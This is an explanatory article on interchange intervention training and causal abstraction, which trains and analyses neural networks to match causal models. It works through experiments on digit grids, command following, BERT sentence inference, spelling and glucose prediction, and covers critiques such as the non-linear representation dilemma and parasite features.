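That figure overstates the match. The causal model's output is "false" for 24 of the swaps, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. Of the eight swaps that should give "true", this network gets only two right, and in both the base and the source are the same input.

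The pair of 0.05 connections causes this. When both inputs are true, each unit gets an extra 0.05 from the other unit's input, and the total exceeds 1 only if both extras are present. The network therefore depends on each unit carrying a little information about the other input, much like leakage in a concept bottleneck, rather than simply combining "the first is true" with "the second is true".

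One training step on such a swap raised the two main weights from 0.45 and 0.5 to about 0.50 and 0.55, and made it slightly easier for the output to be "true". All 32 swaps then matched the causal model, and the four ordinary answers stayed the same. The 0.05 connections remained, but the network could now produce the correct answers without them.

### Digits that point to other digits

The first full experiment used pictures of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer, which is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The causal model has one variable for each digit and a rule for looking up the answer. It uses the known labels for the digits instead of describing how to recognise them.

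Geiger and colleagues divided an early layer of ResNet18, a standard image network, into quarters and assigned each quarter to the digit in the corresponding part of the picture. The training pictures left out certain digits in certain places. For instance, a 2 could appear at the bottom left but never at the top right. The test used the combinations left out of training.

All four variables have the same type, since each is a digit, so the researchers also made swaps between positions. They might copy the state for a digit at the bottom left into the quarter for the top right. They compared this with an untyped version, in which a state could only replace one from the same position, and with two other ways of using the causal model:

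- Multi-task training added small classifiers that had to read each digit from its quarter of the layer. Their errors also adjusted the network itself.
- Data augmentation pasted a random quarter of one picture into another and used the causal model to label the result.

| Training | Right answers, familiar | Right answers, unfamiliar | Matching swaps, familiar | Matching swaps, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
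| Standard | 99.10% | 0% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 99.64% | 0% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| Swaps, untyped | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| Swaps, typed | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| Typed swaps and multi-task | 99.60% | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

The multi-task result shows that a network can contain the right information and still fail. Multi-task training made each digit easy to read from its own quarter, but the network got every unfamiliar grid wrong. Swaps also train the later layers to use that information as the causal model does.

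The jump from 0% to 93.93% overstates what the swaps contributed. Copying a state from the bottom left to the top right can put a 2 where the network has never had one, and the causal model then supplies the right answer. Untyped swaps can't create these missing combinations, and they left the network almost as inaccurate as standard training did. Data augmentation, which creates them by pasting pictures together, raised accuracy to 90.90% on its own. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from covering the missing combinations. The fairest measure of the benefit of changing internal states is the lead of three percentage points over data augmentation.

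The untyped version also had the highest interchange accuracy on familiar pictures and the lowest on unfamiliar ones. Evidently, a network can follow a causal model almost perfectly on inputs like its training data yet hardly follow it on other inputs.

### Following commands and comparing sentences

In the second experiment, a network was given a command, such as "walk to a small red circle", and had to output the actions that would move an agent there across a grid. The causal model extracts the size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object, calculates the horizontal and vertical distances to it, and lists the actions. The researchers assigned a third of one internal state each to size, colour and shape, and half of another to each distance.

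They then tested the network on cases that were not in its training data. For instance, the training data included yellow circles and red squares but no yellow squares. The table gives the share of action sequences that were exactly right, averaged over three training runs.

| New in the test | Standard | Multi-task | Swaps | Swaps and multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing of colour and shape | 56% | 77% | 74% | 80% |
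| Pairing of size and shape | 42% | 39% | 66% | 75% |
| Direction of the target | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 15% |
| Sequences of 11 to 13 actions | 6% | 9% | 10% | 26% |

The causal model would get all of these right, but even the best network matched it on only 12% of swaps in the test with new directions and 8% in the test with longer sequences. So training had not given the network a general way of working out distances.

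The third experiment was the most successful. BERT had to classify the relation between two sentences, as in e-SNLI. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The causal model has only one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. In this example, "happily eats some stale bread" implies "eat some bread", and the causal model combines this relation with the rest of both sentences to get the answer.

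Ordinary fine-tuning had reached about 90% on this test. When Geiger and colleagues assigned the variable to the state above the first sentence's verb, in the sixth layer or later, training on swaps raised both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy to nearly 100%. Earlier layers worked less well, whereas in the digit experiment it was the layers near the output that did not work. Choosing a place for each variable therefore takes some trial and error.

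Data augmentation also produced perfect answers about the sentences, but very low interchange accuracy. The network clearly gave the causal model's answers without following its steps in the chosen place. It might still follow them somewhere the test didn't cover, because data augmentation doesn't train BERT to keep the relation between the verb phrases above the first sentence's verb.

### Letters and blood sugar

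Language models usually read text in chunks of several letters, which makes spelling tasks hard for them. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) taught a small model, T5-small, to represent the letters inside each chunk. Their causal model for reversing a string has a variable for each letter, and they gave each letter its own 16 numbers in T5-small's internal state. If the base input is "abc" and the source input is "def", copying the "d" into the place of the "c" should change the output from "cba" to "dba".

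Accuracy at reversing strings rose from 49% to 60% when the chunks had appeared in training, and from 0.25% to 28% when they had not. At unscrambling words with unfamiliar chunks, it rose from 3% to 73%. But for unfamiliar chunks the researchers also inserted an average state for each letter, which effectively gave the model the spelling, so those gains do not come from training alone. They could do this only because training had given each letter a known place. A model that reads individual letters reversed 99% of the strings with unfamiliar chunks. On tasks where spelling depended on context, such as deciding whether "actuall" should be "actual" or "actually", the trained model scored 47% and the letter-reading model 34%.

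*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) uses the method to train a network that predicts the blood sugar of simulated patients with type 1 diabetes between 30 minutes and two hours after breakfast. The causal model is an established simulator of how the body handles sugar and insulin. The network has 13 modules, one for each of the simulator's variables, such as the amount of sugar in the stomach.

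Training on swaps gave lower average errors at all four times, but the results overlapped with those of ordinary training, and there were too few results for a significance test. The loss for each module also showed which parts of the simulator the network had learned least well, mainly the levels of sugar in the blood and other tissues.

The simulator contains feedback loops, for example between sugar in the blood and sugar in the tissues. Esponera and Cinà removed some of its terms to break the loops. This changed its predictions, but the differences stayed within clinically acceptable limits. The network then learned this simplified version, and they measured its accuracy against the same version. When they used the full simulator as the causal model, none of the four network designs they tried improved on every measure at every time.

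They warn that if the causal model is wrong, training will impose the mistake on the network. Huang and colleagues think training would probably amplify any bias in the causal model. A network with high interchange accuracy can still be wrong, because interchange accuracy measures agreement with the causal model, not with the world. It measures agreement with people only if the causal model is right about how they reason. The causal models for digits, commands and sentences are programs that solve the tasks, and people might solve those tasks differently.

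Esponera and Cinà mention two other uses: training a smaller language model to imitate BERT, and building networks with internal steps known in advance, to test methods of analysing networks. *CAuSE* (2025) uses an adapted form of the loss to generate written explanations of classifiers that combine pictures and text.

### Whether any network matches any algorithm

Researchers also use interchange interventions to analyse networks that are already trained. They keep the network's weights fixed and train only the mapping between its internal states and the variables of the causal model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, analyses the language model Llama this way. The mapping turns an internal state into a new list of numbers. The researchers swap some of these numbers, then reverse the mapping to give the network an altered state. The mapping is usually a rotation, which is like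 turning the axes of a map and giving the same point new coordinates.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, object that such an analysis is empty if the mapping can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Their proof has five premises:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital pictures.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
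3. For every layer and every possible output, some state of that layer would produce that output.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

It follows that some mapping makes the network match the algorithm after every swap, roughly because the mapping can do the algorithm's calculations itself. Suppose a network multiplies 17 by 24 by halving and doubling. By the second premise, the problem, 17 × 24, can be identified from the network's state. A complicated enough mapping could calculate 340 and 68 from this, replace 340 with 360 and add 68 to get 428. By the third premise, some state makes the network output 428, and the mapping can supply that state. The network would then appear to use the teacher's method.

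The second and third premises are idealised. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers before training, if we ignore rounding, and they accept that the third can fail in theory. But their experiments suggest that the problem does not require perfect conditions. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects either both match or both mismatch. With their most complex mapping, a small network with random weights reached over 80% interchange accuracy for an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results.

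They also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With complex mappings, an algorithm for this task matched language models with random weights almost perfectly. These models cannot do the task, so they don't even satisfy the fifth premise, and most of the algorithm must have been in the mapping.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, and finding one can be hard. For an algorithm that stores the first object, even complex mappings reached at most about 50% interchange accuracy. Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that the mapping had not been trained on. A mapping that has only memorised how to get the right outputs can therefore fail on new inputs, so testing on such inputs is one way to detect it.

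### Keeping the mapping simple

The proof does not work if the mapping has to be simple. A rotation can't multiply 17 by 20, so if swapping part of a rotated state gives 428, the network itself must have done more of the computation. Sutter and colleagues accept that restricting the mapping to linear ones, such as rotations, avoids the problem. But this restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks store each variable along straight directions in the space of their internal states.

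That assumption may not always hold. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe small networks that store sequences of symbols by using the direction of a pattern for the symbol and its size for the position. At the time, they knew of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses swaps to train non-linear mappings for such models. Researchers may miss variables that a network uses if they allow only linear mappings, but they can find variables it does not use if they allow any mapping. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

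Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the question of whether a network implements an algorithm to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Putnam and Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems run computations so easily that saying they do means little. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements any algorithm that some mapping matches to it, because the mapping lets a researcher control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, which requires the algorithm's variables to correspond to something the network uses.

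Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or differ in both. If the child does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows. A mapping that works only for the original pictures doesn't support that prediction. This is a good reason to test interchange accuracy on new kinds of input, but it doesn't determine in advance which mappings to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and networks, and between tasks.

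Interchange intervention training has two advantages here over analysing an existing network. The researcher chooses the units before training and copies their values unchanged, so high interchange accuracy can't come from a flexible mapping. The researcher also doesn't have to assume that the network already stores 340 in a simple form, because training is meant to put it there. The method does assume that the chosen units can hold the variable and that the rest of the network can learn to use it. If that is wrong, as it was for the later layers in the digit experiment, interchange accuracy stays low and the researcher can see that training has failed.

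### Swaps that create a connection

Simple mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no competent speaker of English follows: use "is" when the subject is a man and "are" when the subject is a woman. They looked for this rule in a language model, Pythia-1B, using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The mapping appeared to find it, since swapping the supposed variable between a sentence about a man and one about a woman changed which verb the model favoured.

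The model's internal state has one direction that separates men from women and another that pushes the verb towards singular or plural. The mapping connected the two in a way the model normally does not. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that linear mappings can create one whenever two such directions exist and the states are separated clearly enough, and that rotations can too, under stricter conditions.

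They also found a more worrying example, which involved carrying a 1, something a model might plausibly do. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value of a "carry" variable from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, into 27 + 64 could lower the answer from 91 to 81. Yet when the researchers removed the two dimensions that contained the variable, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. Llama most likely did not use those dimensions to add, although models can sometimes make up for a missing part. So a swap that changes an answer by 10 would not be enough to show that a model such as Claude carries a 1.

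A network trained on swaps could have a similar fault if it can produce its ordinary answers without using the chosen units. This is unlikely in the digit experiment, where the four quarters make up the whole layer, so all the information has to pass through them. But in the BERT experiment, the researchers swapped only the state above one word, and the states above the other words could carry the same information. Removing the chosen state and checking whether the ordinary answers get worse would help show whether BERT relies on it.

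### How far the method has scaled

The networks in these training experiments are small by current standards. The largest, BERT, has about 110 million weights. Researchers have used interchange interventions to analyse much larger models, including the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, but not to train them.

Each swap takes an extra run of the network, which adds to the computing power needed. Someone also has to supply the causal model, as *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves* (2026) points out, and work out the value of each variable for every training input. Working out these values is easy for digits with known labels and for made-up sentences with a fixed grammar. It would be much harder for film reviews, where people can mark the words that mattered to them but would struggle to write down the calculation that turns those words into a verdict. The causal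 model can be partial, though. The one for BERT specified a single intermediate step, and the network had to learn the rest from the data.
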